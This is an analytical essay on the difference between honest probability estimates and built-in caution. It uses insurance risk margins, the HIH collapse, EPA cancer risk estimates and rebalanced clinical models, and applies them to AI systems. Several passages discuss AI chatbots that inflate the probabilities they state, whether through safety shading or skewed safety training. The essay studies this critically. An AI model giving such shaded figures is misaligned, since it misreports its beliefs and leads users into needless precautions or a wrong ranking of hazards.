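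The International Actuarial Association's *Measurement of Liabilities for Insurance Contracts* recommends a current estimate plus a risk margin for both regulatory reports and ordinary accounts. Its working group started from a request by international insurance supervisors, who hoped a shared method would save insurers work. But regulators and investors want different margins. The American Academy of Actuaries (2008), commenting on a draft, explained that investors see the margin as the reward for accepting risk, whereas regulators see it as a buffer against moderately bad results. Gutterman, Bell and Nyce (2009), in *Risk Margins*, list four possible objectives: the price of bearing risk, the cost of bearing it, a confidence level, and a shock absorber.

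This is probably the strongest of the documented reasons, because the same estimate can serve readers who need different amounts of caution. The accounting board refused to make its risk adjustment large enough to make it highly certain that the insurer could pay. It accepted that regulators might want that, but thought it would not help investors decide whether to put money into the company. If the estimate had included the caution, one group would have had to use a number built for the other. The two people asking about the same medicines, one with a threshold of 1% and the other with 10%, also need different amounts of caution from the same estimate.

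The board also published the arguments against a separate adjustment. No single method is clearly right, some methods are hard to explain, and the systems cost money. An insurer could use the adjustment to bring back the bias that the rules had removed from the estimate. Nobody can check the adjustment afterwards either. Over time an insurer can compare its probabilities with what happened, but the results won't show whether the 75th percentile was a better choice than the 80th. The board went ahead because it thought an explicit measure would give a clearer view of the risk, reveal policies priced too low for their risk, and show changes in risk promptly.

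The board's answer on comparability was weaker, since it conceded that confidence levels might not be directly comparable between insurers. It also conceded that they mean less when outcomes are not normally distributed, as is often the case in insurance. It kept the disclosure because it had found no better way to compare insurers and because a confidence level is fairly easy to explain. HM Treasury also called the disclosure imperfect, and concluded that its costs outweigh its benefits for government bodies.

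Most of the reasons these documents give for the reform are about comparing companies, serving investors and agreeing with market prices. The board's remarks on bias fit the idea that estimates should express belief and that caution belongs in what people do, but the documents don't support describing the whole reform that way. The recitals do not present it as a response to Equitable Life or to managers who smoothed their profits. Those are reasonable arguments for the change, but they come from later readers. Some of the official reasons also have no counterpart in AI, such as the need for a price at which another company would take over an insurer's obligations.

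### HIH and the missing margin

The Australian insurer HIH is the usual example of what can happen when an insurer holds no margin. It was the country's second-largest general insurer, with 35% of the market for professional indemnity insurance, which pays when accountants, architects and other professionals make costly mistakes. Such claims can take many years to settle. According to the Australian Treasury's *The rise and fall of HIH Insurance Group*, HIH's accounts for June 2000 showed assets of A$8.3 billion and liabilities of A$7.4 billion. HIH went into provisional liquidation on 15 March 2001. Its collapse was the largest corporate failure in Australian history, and by August estimates of the shortfall ran from A$3.6 billion to A$5.3 billion.

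A Royal Commission under Justice Neville Owen spent 18 months investigating the causes of HIH's collapse. The Australian Treasury's *Report of the HIH Royal Commission* (2003), which published his findings, says the primary reason was the failure to provide properly for future claims. Song (2024), in *HIH Case Study*, a training course based mainly on the Commission's report, describes the under-provisioning as deliberate. People at HIH regarded it as an "efficient" and "smart" way to run an insurer. They held no margin above the central estimate and relied on reinsurance to pay if claims turned out worse.

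Reinsurance can be sensible, as long as the reinsurer really takes on the risk. HIH relied heavily on "financial reinsurance", which can improve a company's accounts while transferring little risk. The company's founder and chief executive, Ray Williams, was later convicted of authorising an annual report that he knew was misleading. The report overstated profit by A$92.4 million because of an arrangement wrongly described as reinsurance.

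The rules of the time did little to stop this. They did not require a safety margin or an actuary's advice. An insurer's assets had to exceed its liabilities by the greatest of A$2 million, 20% of the previous year's premiums and 15% of outstanding claims. All three tests relied on the insurer's own figure for its liabilities. An insurer that left A$1 billion out of its claims provisions would therefore report A$1 billion more surplus, and if the 15% test applied, the surplus it was required to hold would also fall by A$150 million.

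HIH's central estimate was itself much too low, which complicates the lesson. Insurance News' *APRA disqualifies HIH actuary* reports that the regulator found David Slee, the consulting actuary, had used unrealistic assumptions to reach an unreasonably low estimate of the claims. He appealed and lost, according to Insurance News' *APRA disqualification decision upheld*. The regulator had also criticised his "uncritical acceptance" of data from HIH's managers. HIH provided 80% of his firm's revenue in 2000, although Owen stopped short of finding that this had compromised Slee's independence.

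Some of the missing claims came with companies HIH bought. It paid about A$300 million for a rival, FAI, without examining its books. FAI's managers had been manipulating claims estimates and hiding the results from their board, auditors and actuaries. By June 2000 HIH had recognised more than A$530 million of losses from FAI's under-provisioning. HIH also charged too little for its own policies. The Australian Treasury's *Aftermath of the HIH collapse* describes the result as a spiral in which the company used current premiums to pay past claims.

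PropertyCasualty360's *HIH Debacle* (2003) puts HIH's claims provisions at A$3.1 billion in December 2000 and the later estimate of their shortfall at up to A$4.3 billion. A 20% margin would have added A$620 million, about a seventh of that shortfall. HIH had no margin and little capital, but its false estimate caused most of the damage, so the case does not cleanly show what happens when an insurer removes hidden caution and puts nothing in its place. An honest central estimate without a margin would have been too low about half the time, by amounts that a well-capitalised insurer could survive.

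People could have noticed the under-provisioning earlier. When HIH's Swiss majority shareholder sold its stake in 1998, the sale document included a table of how past claims had developed, which first revealed the problem to the public. Investors still applied for more shares than were on offer. The directors relied on the actuary's reports and the auditors' view of them, but the auditors had no actuarial expertise and did not speak to the actuary directly. Owen found little evidence that the board had used "the 'benefit of hindsight'" to compare earlier estimates with the claims that followed. That comparison would have exposed the problem without requiring any theory of risk.

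APRA published draft reforms in April 2000, almost a year before HIH collapsed, though Australia's compulsory margin is often called a response to the collapse. The drafts included stricter rules on valuing liabilities. HIH tried to raise capital in anticipation of the reforms, partly through a joint venture with the German insurer Allianz. The venture's premiums went into a trust, which cut HIH off from about A$1 billion a year that it needed for old claims, and HIH failed within ten weeks. Parliament passed the reforms in September 2001. According to the Australian Treasury, the collapse accelerated and widened a change already under way.

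### Interest rates and bargaining

The separate margin had a difficult start in Europe because interest rates were very low when Solvency II took effect. The cost-of-capital formula discounts each future year's cost, so lower interest rates give distant years more weight. The effect is large for annuities but very small for a five-year block of claims. The table below compares the earlier five-year example with business that needs capital of 100 every year for 40 years.

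| | Margin when interest rates are 4% | Margin when interest rates are 1% | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five years, original 6% formula | 16.4 | 17.6 | 7% |
| Forty years, original 6% formula | 118.8 | 197.0 | 66% |
| Forty years, current UK life formula | 34.0 | 49.0 | 44% |

In the example, the insurer's estimate of how long people will live and its uncertainty about that estimate stay the same. Lower interest rates alone increase the margin by 66%. The effect is larger in practice because the capital requirements for long-term business usually rise as interest rates fall.

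Britain changed the formula after it left the European Union. Regulations that took effect on 31 December 2023 cut the cost-of-capital rate from 6% to 4%. For life business they also added a taper, under which each year's capital counts for 10% less than the previous year's, down to a minimum weight of 25%. The argument for the taper is that long-term risks are not independent from year to year. If a medical breakthrough lengthens lives in year three, the same breakthrough cannot surprise the insurer again in year four. The government expected the changes to reduce the margin by about 65% for long-term life insurers and 30% for general insurers.

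The European Union made a smaller cut. EIOPA advised keeping the rate at 6% in 2020, the Commission suggested 5% the following year, and Directive (EU) 2025/2 set it at 4.75%. The directive applies from 30 January 2027 and also gives less weight to later years. In the comparison of methods above, a margin of 46 at the original 6% rate would become 37 at 4.75% and 31 at 4%, before any reduction for later years.

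These figures look more negotiated than measured. Article 77 defines the rate as the extra return an insurer would have to pay for capital, and there is no obvious reason for that to be 4% in London and 4.75% in Paris. The British government said it wanted its reforms to support growth and free insurers to make long-term investments. Those may be good aims, but they don't show what another insurer would charge to take over a block of annuities.

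A defender of hidden caution could reasonably count this in its favour. Once a margin has its own line in the accounts, everyone can see how much money it ties up, and those who would benefit from a smaller one know what to ask for. A cushion hidden in a mortality table is harder to lobby against. An AI developer that published its action thresholds could expect similar pressure from customers who find the system too careful. But the hidden cushions also shrank, as interest rates fell and weak firms made adjustments, and policyholders had no way to tell. In the recent revisions, both the old and new rates are public, so anyone can calculate the difference, and no insurer had to change its estimate of the death rate.

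The separation also leaves an insurer with a reason to distort the best estimate. If the law fixes the formula for the margin, a company that wants lower provisions can still choose more optimistic assumptions about claims, as HIH's actuary did. A nervous actuary can instead keep some of the old caution in the assumptions, so the insurer holds a hidden margin as well as the visible one. An honest estimate can also be too low if the data contain no example of a rare disaster.

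Article 83 of Solvency II requires insurers to compare their best estimates regularly with experience. If the estimates are consistently too high or too low, the insurer must correct its methods or assumptions. This check works only because the estimate is meant to be unbiased. If an actuary expected 100 deaths but deliberately assumed 120, a count of 100 would differ from the estimate without indicating a mistake, and a count of 115 would look like good news when it should be a warning.

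## When shading equals moving a threshold, and when it does not

If only one decision depends on a probability and the losses are always the same, a system can get the same choices by shading the probability or by moving the threshold. Shading causes problems when other people use the probability, or when someone compares it with other numbers or uses it in a further calculation.

### One decision with fixed losses

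The proof is easiest in *odds*, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, or 1/9. Suppose a system shades every answer by multiplying the odds by 9. If its credence is p, its stated probability s satisfies

s / (1 − s) = 9p / (1 − p).

A user who acts whenever s is above 50% acts when the left side is greater than 1, which happens when 9p > 1 − p, or p > 1/10. So this user always makes the same choice as someone who hears the unshaded credence and acts when it is above 10%.

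| Credence | Stated probability, odds multiplied by 9 | Is it above 50%? | Is the credence above 10%? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 32% | No | No |
| 9% | 47% | No | No |
| 12% | 55% | Yes | Yes |
| 40% | 86% | Yes | Yes |

The same argument works for any threshold. If a missed harm causes a loss of M and a needless precaution causes a loss of C, the action threshold is C/(C + M), and multiplying the odds by M/C moves that threshold to 50%. A developer whose system multiplies odds by 9 has therefore decided, perhaps without noticing, that a missed harm is nine times as bad as a needless precaution.

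Elkan proved that changing the mix of training examples can have the same effect as moving the threshold. Standard learning algorithms produce classifiers that use a 50% threshold. To make a classifier behave as if its threshold were t, a developer can multiply the number of harmless examples in the training data by t/(1 − t). For a threshold of 10%, that is 1/9, so the developer deletes eight of every nine harmless examples or gives each harmless example one-ninth of its original weight. This works because, by Bayes' rule, the odds that a case is harmful equal the odds of harm in the population times a factor for how strongly the case's features point to harm. Changing the mix of examples changes only the population odds.

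Rebalancing was already common, but Elkan wrote that nobody had published the correct general formula. He supplied it but advised against relying on it, arguing that rebalancing has little effect on what standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods learn. He recommended training on the data as they are and then calculating the best decision from the estimated probabilities.

Shading is harmless if the shaded probability never leaves the system. A filter that blocks suspicious messages might raise its scores and block at 50%, or keep the original scores and block at 10%. Nobody outside the system could tell which method it used, so the developer can choose whichever is easier to build.

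The equivalence also requires the user to know whether the system shades its probabilities, or the caution is counted twice. A user who applies a 10% threshold to the shaded number acts whenever the system's credence is above 1/82, about 1.2%, as if a missed harm were 81 times as bad as a needless precaution.

### Different users, different thresholds

Even a single user may need more than one threshold. Elkan gives illustrative figures for a bank that must approve or refuse card payments. Refusing a fraudulent payment gains the bank $20, and refusing a legitimate one costs it $20 because it annoys the customer. Approving a legitimate payment earns 2% of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. The bank should therefore refuse a $20 payment if the probability of fraud is above 34%, and a $1,000 payment if it is above 3.8%. To use a 50% cut-off for both, the bank would have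 to multiply the odds of fraud by about 2 for the small payment and by about 25 for the large one, so no fixed amount of shading would work for both.

With several users, the thresholds vary more, and for reasons the forecaster can't see. *Omnipredictors* (Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a test for an infectious disease. The same probability of infection might be low enough for someone to go for a stroll but too high for them to go to work in a nursing home. Treatments not yet invented will have their own thresholds.

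Publishing the factor would solve most of this. If everyone knows that the system multiplies odds by 9, anyone who hears "32%" can divide the odds by 9, recover the original 5%, and apply their own threshold. But then the shading protects nobody, because it affects a user's choice only if the user takes the number at face value. Users can't undo some kinds of shading even if they know about them. If a system never states a danger below 20%, it reports both 2% and 15% as "20%", and the user can't recover the original number.

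### Comparing hazards and combining estimates

Multiplying all the odds by the same factor never changes which of two hazards looks larger, but it can mislead someone choosing between two precautions. Suppose one would cut a risk from 40% to 30% and the other would cut an equally serious risk from 5% to 1%. The first prevents 10 harms per hundred people and the second prevents 4. If the odds are all multiplied by 9, the first seems to cut the risk by 6 percentage points (86% to 79%) and the second by 24 (32% to 8%), so the less useful precaution looks almost four times as good.

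If the amount of shading differs between subjects, it can reverse the ranking of two hazards. Suppose a system's credence is 4% for one hazard and 10% for another. If it multiplies the odds of the first by 5 and leaves the second unshaded, it will state 17% for the first and 10% for the second. A chatbot could easily do this if its training had made it more cautious about medicines than about ladders. Someone who asked it which of two risks to deal with first would get the wrong answer, even though neither stated probability was below the system's credence.

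Caution also builds up when one estimate feeds into the next. Suppose one AI system reads the evidence, a second summarises it and a third advises the user, and each doubles the odds to be on the safe side. A credence of 5% becomes about 10%, then 17%, then 30%. No single adjustment is extreme, but the third system cannot separate the evidence from the added caution in the 17% it receives.

### Cancer risks at the Environmental Protection Agency

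American regulators of cancer-causing chemicals argued about this problem for years. *The Perils of Prudence* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1986) describes how the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated cancer risks. The agency's 1986 guidelines aimed for a "plausible upper bound" on the risk rather than a best estimate. The agency often assumed that factories ran at full capacity. It assumed that the person most at risk spent their whole life outdoors at the most polluted spot. It converted doses from mice to people by surface area instead of body weight, which raised the risk estimate about 13-fold. It also used the most sensitive strain of animal and counted benign tumours along with malignant ones.

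Each of these choices may be defensible by itself. But if a risk is the product of five independent factors, and an assessor sets each at twice its expected value, the result is 32 times the expected risk. Nichols and Zeckhauser also report an exercise on perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning fluid, in which decision analysts tried two alternative values for each of three factors. The highest estimate was 35,000 times the lowest. Nobody could say which combination was best, but the agency's standard procedure would have used the cautious value for every factor, producing the highest estimate.

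Using the same confidence level at every step doesn't help. Suppose an assessor multiplies the 95th percentiles of five independent, equally uncertain lognormal factors. The true product then has about 1 chance in 8,500 of exceeding the assessor's figure, although each factor has 1 chance in 20 of exceeding its own 95th percentile.

Their strongest argument concerns a choice between two chemicals. Chemical A gives a person a 1 in 10,000 chance of cancer for each year of exposure. Chemical B is probably harmless, but has a 5% chance of carrying a risk of 1 in 1,000. A regulator who compares upper bounds bans B and leaves people exposed to A. Yet the overall chance of cancer from B is 5% of 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 20,000, which is half the risk from A. If a million people are exposed, banning B leads to about 100 cancers a year, while banning A would lead to an average of 50.

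(Nichols and Zeckhauser's own figure for A is about 10 cancers a year among a million people, but 1 in 10,000 of a million is 100. They also give 100 as the bad case for B, where the stated risk implies 1,000. The comparison comes out the same way.)

The agency had written guidelines, but following the same rule everywhere exaggerated some risks more than others. If assessors always use the most sensitive species, the exaggeration grows with the number of species tested. It is also likely to be larger for chemicals known only from animal experiments than for those with data on people. Nichols and Zeckhauser imagine one substance that is twice as dangerous as another. If assessors overstate the first risk by a factor of 2 and the second by a factor of 10, the safer substance looks two and a half times as dangerous. If the two are substitutes, such as competing pesticides, banning the safer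 one pushes people towards the more dangerous one.

Something close to this happened when the EPA tightened its limit on lead in petrol in 1985. Critics objected that refiners would replace the lead with benzene, which causes cancer. For benzene, the agency extrapolated from heavily exposed workers to doses more than a thousand times lower. For lead, it counted only effects that researchers had documented near current exposure levels, and its estimate of adult deaths covered only white men aged 40 to 59. The comparison therefore greatly overstated benzene's harm relative to lead's. This made no difference, because even the inflated benzene estimate was fewer than four cases a year from service stations, and further analysis suggested that benzene emissions would probably fall.

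Nichols and Zeckhauser wanted regulators to use the expected value of the risk. If scientists give a 90% chance to a risk of 1 in 100,000 and a 10% chance to a risk of 1 in 10,000, the expected risk is about 2 in 100,000. This is a fifth of the upper bound but nearly twice the most likely figure, so a best estimate of this kind already accounts for the worse possibility. People who dread cancer more than other deaths can give it more weight when they decide what to do, which changes the loss but not the probability. Similarly, a homeowner may pay $200 for fire insurance to cover an expected loss of $100 without overestimating the chance of a fire.

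They admitted that regulators couldn't adopt this straight away. At several steps, such as extrapolating from high doses to low ones, nobody had an objective way to judge how likely each assumption was to be right, and the only option was to ask experts for their opinions. A defender of the EPA could fairly answer that using an upper bound at least avoids inventing those probabilities.

In Discover Magazine's *Who's Exaggerating?*, Adam Finkel, the director of health standards at the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, replied to critics in Congress that risk experts may not be overcautious at all. He could be right even if every assumption on Nichols and Zeckhauser's list leans the same way, because an estimate can also leave things out, as the lead analysis did when it ignored women and most men. People also vary in sensitivity, which regulators gave as their main reason for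 relying on the most sensitive animals.

The published estimates make it hard to tell who was right about the overall level. The EPA's political leaders usually received only the upper bound, without a range or a most likely figure, so, as with old insurance provisions, it was hard to see how much caution it included. The argument about rankings holds even if Finkel was right, because estimates that are about right on average can still put hazards in the wrong order if some are too high and others too low.

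Critics also continued to object well beyond the 1980s that policy choices were entering the estimates and being presented as science. The Cato Institute published a version of this objection in 1991, and the Mercatus Center published another in 2012. Both organisations favour lighter regulation, so they are probably quicker to notice overestimates than omissions. The objection doesn't depend on their politics, though, since it would apply equally to a hidden choice that lowered the estimates.

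### Clinical models trained on rebalanced data

Medical researchers have tested Elkan's equivalence on a large scale, mostly unintentionally. Many diseases are rare, and a model that flags only patients whose predicted risk is above 50% may miss nearly everyone who is ill. Researchers often respond by balancing the training data so that half the patients have the disease. They delete records of healthy patients, duplicate those of sick ones, or blend the records of real sick patients to create artificial ones, a method called SMOTE.

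van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, tested all three methods with logistic regression, a standard statistical model for probabilities. They simulated 24 situations with different numbers of patients and predictors and different rates of disease, and ran each one 2,000 times. Balancing never improved the models' typical ability to rank sick patients above healthy ones, and it greatly inflated the stated risks.

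They measured the inflation with the *calibration intercept*, the amount you add to the logarithm of a model's odds to make its average prediction right. Zero is ideal, and a negative number means that the predicted risks are too high. By the equivalence proof, if 10% of patients have the disease, balancing the data multiplies the odds by 9, so the intercept should be −ln 9, or about −2.2.

| Patients with the disease | Factor by which balancing multiplies the odds | Predicted intercept | Median intercepts in the simulations |
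| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 2.3 | −0.85 | −0.7 or lower |
| 10% | 9 | −2.20 | −2.1 or lower |
| 1% | 99 | −4.60 | −4.5 or lower |

Without balancing, the median intercepts were between −0.05 and 0.03. In the last row, a patient with an actual risk of 1% would hear a figure of about 50%.

The same study includes real data on 3,369 premenopausal women with a growth on or near an ovary. About 20% of the growths were malignant. An ordinary model with a threshold of 50% caught only about 30% of the cancers, while correctly clearing 96% of the women without cancer. Balancing the data raised the share of cancers caught to around 70% but lowered the share of other women correctly cleared to about three-quarters. Leaving the data alone and lowering the threshold to 19% did about as well on both measures, so for this one decision shading and moving the threshold were interchangeable, as the proof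 implies.

The two gave different results for doctors with other thresholds. van den Goorbergh and colleagues calculated each model's *net benefit*, which counts the patients a doctor rightly treats and subtracts the needless treatments, weighted according to the doctor's threshold. At thresholds of 30% and above, the models trained on balanced data had a negative net benefit, so a doctor who relied on their probabilities would have done better to treat nobody.

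Real data from other areas of medicine give similar results. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) retrained models on ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients, changing only the balance of the training data. The models' ability to rank patients typically changed very little and, if anything, got worse. The Brier score worsened by 0.029 to 0.080, depending on the method. For coronary artery disease, which 11% of the patients had, the equivalence predicts an intercept of −2.08. Duplicating the sick patients produced exactly that intercept, and the Brier score rose from 0.089 to 0.201.

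One exception was a very large dataset on low blood sugar in intensive care, where deleting common cases improved the ranking but made calibration much worse. Another was a model of cardiovascular deaths that severely overstated risks even without balancing, and SMOTE slightly improved it. Andersen and colleagues tried only a full 50:50 balance, and a milder correction might distort less.

Someone who knows how a researcher balanced the data can often reverse the effect. In simulations by van den Goorbergh and colleagues, shifting all the log-odds by one constant corrected the average prediction in almost every situation. Piccininni and colleagues, in *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance*, propose a correction formula for models trained on balanced data, and corrected models generally did better than uncorrected ones.

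Inflated probabilities are harder to correct in more flexible models. Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024), in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, compared 30 combinations of algorithm and balancing method in 18 simulated situations, with 2,000 datasets for each. Models trained without correction were always at least as well calibrated as those trained with it, and adjusting the inflated models afterwards did not always work. Results from Andersen and colleagues suggest why. When they duplicated the sick patients in their data on undiagnosed diabetes, one kind of model had an intercept of −3.27, close to the −3.18 expected from the equivalence. Another kind, trained on the same data, had an intercept of −1.36, and its predictions were also too extreme. Dividing by a single factor won't restore this second model's probabilities, because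 they no longer differ from the originals by a single factor.

None of these were language models, but a developer could produce a similar effect by filling a chatbot's safety training with dangerous cases that are rare in ordinary use. The chatbot might learn that danger is common, even though nobody decided to shade its probabilities. If so, the developer would also be less likely to know what factor to divide by.

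### Forecasts for users nobody has met

Computer scientists have asked what a forecast must be like to serve users whose losses the forecaster doesn't know. Part of the answer is easy. Gopalan and colleagues show that the true probability serves everyone, because the best action for any set of losses depends on the evidence only through that probability. The losses come in at the last step, when someone picks an action. No real system has the true probabilities, however, so they define a more modest goal. A predictor f is an *omnipredictor* for a family of loss functions and a collection C of competing decision rules if, for every loss function ℓ in the family, there is a way k of turning its predictions into actions such that

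E[ℓ(y, k(f(x)))] ≤ min E[ℓ(y, c(x))] + δ, with the minimum over all rules c in C.

Here x is what the system knows about a case, y is what happens, E is the average over cases, and δ is a small allowance for error. In words, a user with any losses in the family can apply a simple rule of their own to the prediction, without going back to the data, and do almost as well as the best rule in C for those losses. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (2025) contrasts this with the conventional wisdom that each new loss function requires a newly trained model.

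Surprisingly, such predictors are feasible. Gopalan and colleagues prove that a predictor only needs to be *multicalibrated*, which means roughly that its probabilities match the frequencies within each of many overlapping groups of cases as well as overall. This kind of training does not use the users' losses. The guarantee covers a broad class of losses, including those that weight false alarms and missed harms differently, but it can fail for losses with more awkward shapes or if C contains more complicated rules.

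Taken literally, the definition permits some shading. The rule k can be anything, so a user who knew that a system had multiplied all its odds by 9 could choose a k that divides them by 9 and lose nothing. But in their proofs, Gopalan and colleagues use essentially the rule that a user would apply if the predictions were true probabilities. That rule no longer works if the predictions are shaded and the user doesn't know it.

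A user with a long enough record can sometimes discover the correction. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) shows that, among adjustments that keep the predictions in order, an old method called Pool Adjacent Violators finds one that works for all decisions at once. The method replaces each stated probability with the observed frequency and merges neighbouring groups whose frequencies are out of order. In the invented record of drug interactions, it would turn the shaded 20%, 50% and 90% back into 2%, 20% and 70%. But this takes hundreds of outcomes, which a patient with one question doesn't have. The method also can't restore the order of hazards that the system shaded by different amounts.

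Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023), in *U-Calibration*, start from the user's side. They imagine a person who believes each forecast and takes whatever action it makes best. The person's *regret* is how much worse they do than they would have done by knowing only the overall frequency of the event. Each possible user corresponds to a proper scoring rule, so one can define the *U-calibration error* of a series of forecasts p₁, p₂, … with outcomes x₁, x₂, … as the regret of the worst-off user:

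UCal = the largest value, over all bounded proper scoring rules ℓ, of Σ ℓ(pₜ, xₜ) − Σ ℓ(β, xₜ).

Here β is the overall frequency, and the sums run over all forecasts. The restriction to bounded rules limits everyone's stakes.

A good Brier score doesn't guarantee that this error is small. Kleinberg and colleagues describe a forecaster who only ever says 0% or 100% and is right 80% of the time, predicting events that occur half the time. The forecaster's average Brier score is 0.20, which beats the 0.25 from always saying 50%. But a user with a threshold of 10% gains 40 units per hundred events by ignoring the forecaster and always acting, and only 30 by following the forecasts, because each wrong "0%" loses so much. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the same kind of failure is possible for any single scoring rule.

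Calibration does protect every user. For users whose gains and losses lie between −1 and 1 on each occasion, total regret is at most four times the calibration error. This error is the sum, across all stated probabilities, of the gap between the number of events each probability implies and the number that occurred. In the drug record, the error is zero for the unshaded credences and 180 + 30 + 2 = 212 events for the shaded ones. For the shaded credences, the guarantee is therefore only that total regret is at most 848 over 1,110 pairs of medicines, which is close to useless.

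To work out how much that shading would harm a particular user, suppose they handle all 1,110 pairs and a missed interaction is nine times as bad as a needless precaution, which makes the threshold 10%.

| What the user knows | What the user does | Missed interactions | Needless precautions | Total loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unshaded credences | Acts on the pairs at 20% and 70% | 20 | 83 | 263 |
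| Only the overall rate of 4% | Never acts | 47 | 0 | 423 |
| Shaded probabilities | Acts on every pair | 0 | 1,063 | 1,063 |

The shaded forecasts leave this user worse off than having no individual forecasts at all.

Users don't need exact calibration. If a forecaster shifts each forecast by a tiny random amount, no two forecasts are the same, so the calibration error can become very large even though hardly any user would act differently. Kleinberg and colleagues give a forecasting method whose U-calibration error grows only with the square root of the number of forecasts. No method can achieve that rate for ordinary calibration error in the worst case. They also show that checking only users who act on a single threshold, for every threshold from 0 to 100%, gives the U-calibration error to within a factor of two. A developer could therefore test a model's stated probabilities for all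 users without guessing who they are.

These results apply only to users who take a forecast at face value. The comparison in U-calibration is also easy to pass, since a forecaster who always states the overall frequency has no regret, even though nobody can tell from the forecasts which cases to worry about.

### A distorted probability in its own column

Actuaries sometimes distort probabilities on purpose, and do it without misleading anyone. In 2000 Shaun Wang proposed a formula for pricing risk, now known as the *Wang transform*. It changes a probability p into

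g(p) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + λ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The formula finds the point on the bell curve that corresponds to p, moves it along by λ, and turns it back into a probability. A larger λ means more caution, while 0% and 100% stay where they are. If an insurer's losses follow the normal distribution, the effect is to add λ standard deviations to the average. An insurer with a best estimate of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 100 would have a margin of 25 at λ = 0.25.

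For a single policy, the insurer applies the transform to the probability of having to pay. Here is the calculation for a person with a 1% chance of dying this year, again with λ = 0.25.

| | Best estimate | After the transform | Margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Life cover: £100,000 if the person dies | £1,000 | £1,890 | £890 |
| Annuity: £10,000 if the person lives | £9,900 | £9,950 | £50 |

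The transformed figures correspond to a death rate of 1.9% for the life cover and 0.5% for the annuity. An actuary working on the old prudent basis would have used two such rates as assumptions. With the transform, they are used only to calculate the last column, and a reader can recover the 1% by subtracting the margin.

An AI system could also apply this transform to its credence before choosing an action. If its threshold is 10%, it will then act whenever its credence is above 6.3%, so the distortion again amounts to a lower threshold. The system can still report the undistorted probability to anyone who asks for it.

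## Uncertainty that belongs in the credence itself

An actuary who raises a 1% death rate to 1.9% for safety can subtract the margin to recover the 1%, but this is useful only if the 1% was a complete estimate. A defender of caution can object that first estimates are rarely complete. Calculations contain mistakes and records leave out rare disasters, so a system that allows for both will often expect more harm than it would from the data alone. These increases belong in the system's credence, and leaving them out would make its stated probability too low.

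Suppose the studies the model has read imply a 0.5% chance of a dangerous interaction between the two medicines. The model also assigns a 5% chance to newer findings having overturned those studies, in which case it would put the risk at 30%. Its credence is the weighted average of the two cases, 0.95 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 30%, or about 2%.

| Figure | What it includes | What would justify changing it |
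| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | The studies, taken at face value | New studies |
| 2% | The chance that the studies are wrong | Evidence about how often such studies turn out wrong |
| 20% | A safety loading | A change in how bad the outcomes are |

Only the step from 2% to 20% is shading.

Caution can also enter through the *prior*, the probability the system assigns to an interaction before considering evidence about this particular pair. By Bayes' rule, a prior with odds nine times too high makes the final odds nine times too high, just as if the system had shaded the answer itself. A high prior is based on evidence if it reflects how often similar pairs interact, but raising it because interactions are dangerous adds a safety loading at an earlier step.

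### Claims that no record contains

Insurers had to make this distinction when Solvency II required a best estimate that averages over every possible payment. A firm's records contain only what has already happened. *Solvency II Technical Provisions for General Insurers* (2015), by a working party of the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries, calls the possibilities missing from those records "events not in data". Asbestos claims were once among them. Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, suggested that future examples might include harm from nanotechnology or a tsunami in Florida.

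Suppose an insurer's records show average claims of 500 a year, and each year there is also a 1% chance of an extra claim of 1,000, of a kind the insurer has never seen. That possible claim adds 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 to the average, so the true average is 510. An estimate of 510 is 10 too high in 99 years out of 100 and 990 too low in the remaining year. These errors cancel, so the extra 10 is part of an accurate estimate, not a safety margin. Without it, the estimate would be closer in most years but too low on average.

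This is hard to check from experience. There is a 74% chance that 30 years of records contain no such claim, and until one occurs, an honest estimate of 510 looks the same as an estimate of 500 with a hidden margin of 10. The guidance the working party collected offers other ways to tell them apart. European supervisors said that allowing for uncertainty means making sure the estimate is a true average, not adding margins. Lloyd's wanted a separate, visible amount for the missing events, and in most circumstances ruled out "just being more prudent" in the assumptions.

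The working party also pointed out that the adjustment can be negative, for example if a court may soon rule in the insurer's favour. Managers often add an amount to the actuary's figure. If they can name the events it covers, some of it may belong in the best estimate. Otherwise, the insurer will probably have to remove it as a margin. A developer could likewise ask what a model's upward adjustments are for and whether the model ever adjusts downwards.

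The actuaries had not agreed on how to calculate the amount. One method, which Lloyd's encouraged, assumes that the records miss the worst outcomes, perhaps the worst 1 in 200, and works out how much they would add to the average. The result depends heavily on how variable the claims are. If they follow a lognormal distribution with a standard deviation of a tenth of the average, restoring the worst 1 in 200 adds about 0.2%. If the standard deviation is as large as the average, it adds 3.7%. There is usually little evidence about what share of outcomes the records miss, so an insurer that wanted a hidden margin could probably include one in this amount.

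### The chance that the argument is wrong

When a calculated probability is tiny, the correction for error can be much larger than the probability itself. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. Write X for the catastrophe, A for "the argument is sound" and ¬A for "the argument has a flaw". Then

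P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | ¬A) P(¬A).

Suppose the argument has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that even if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is only 1 in 1,000. The case where the argument is flawed then adds one in a million to the probability of catastrophe. The case where it is sound adds about one in a billion, so the total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

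The chance of a flaw may be higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 and 10 of every 1,000 medical papers if they all received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals. They also discuss an analysis that put the chance of an American particle collider destroying the Earth by one particular route below 2 in a billion per year of operation. The argument took about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%.

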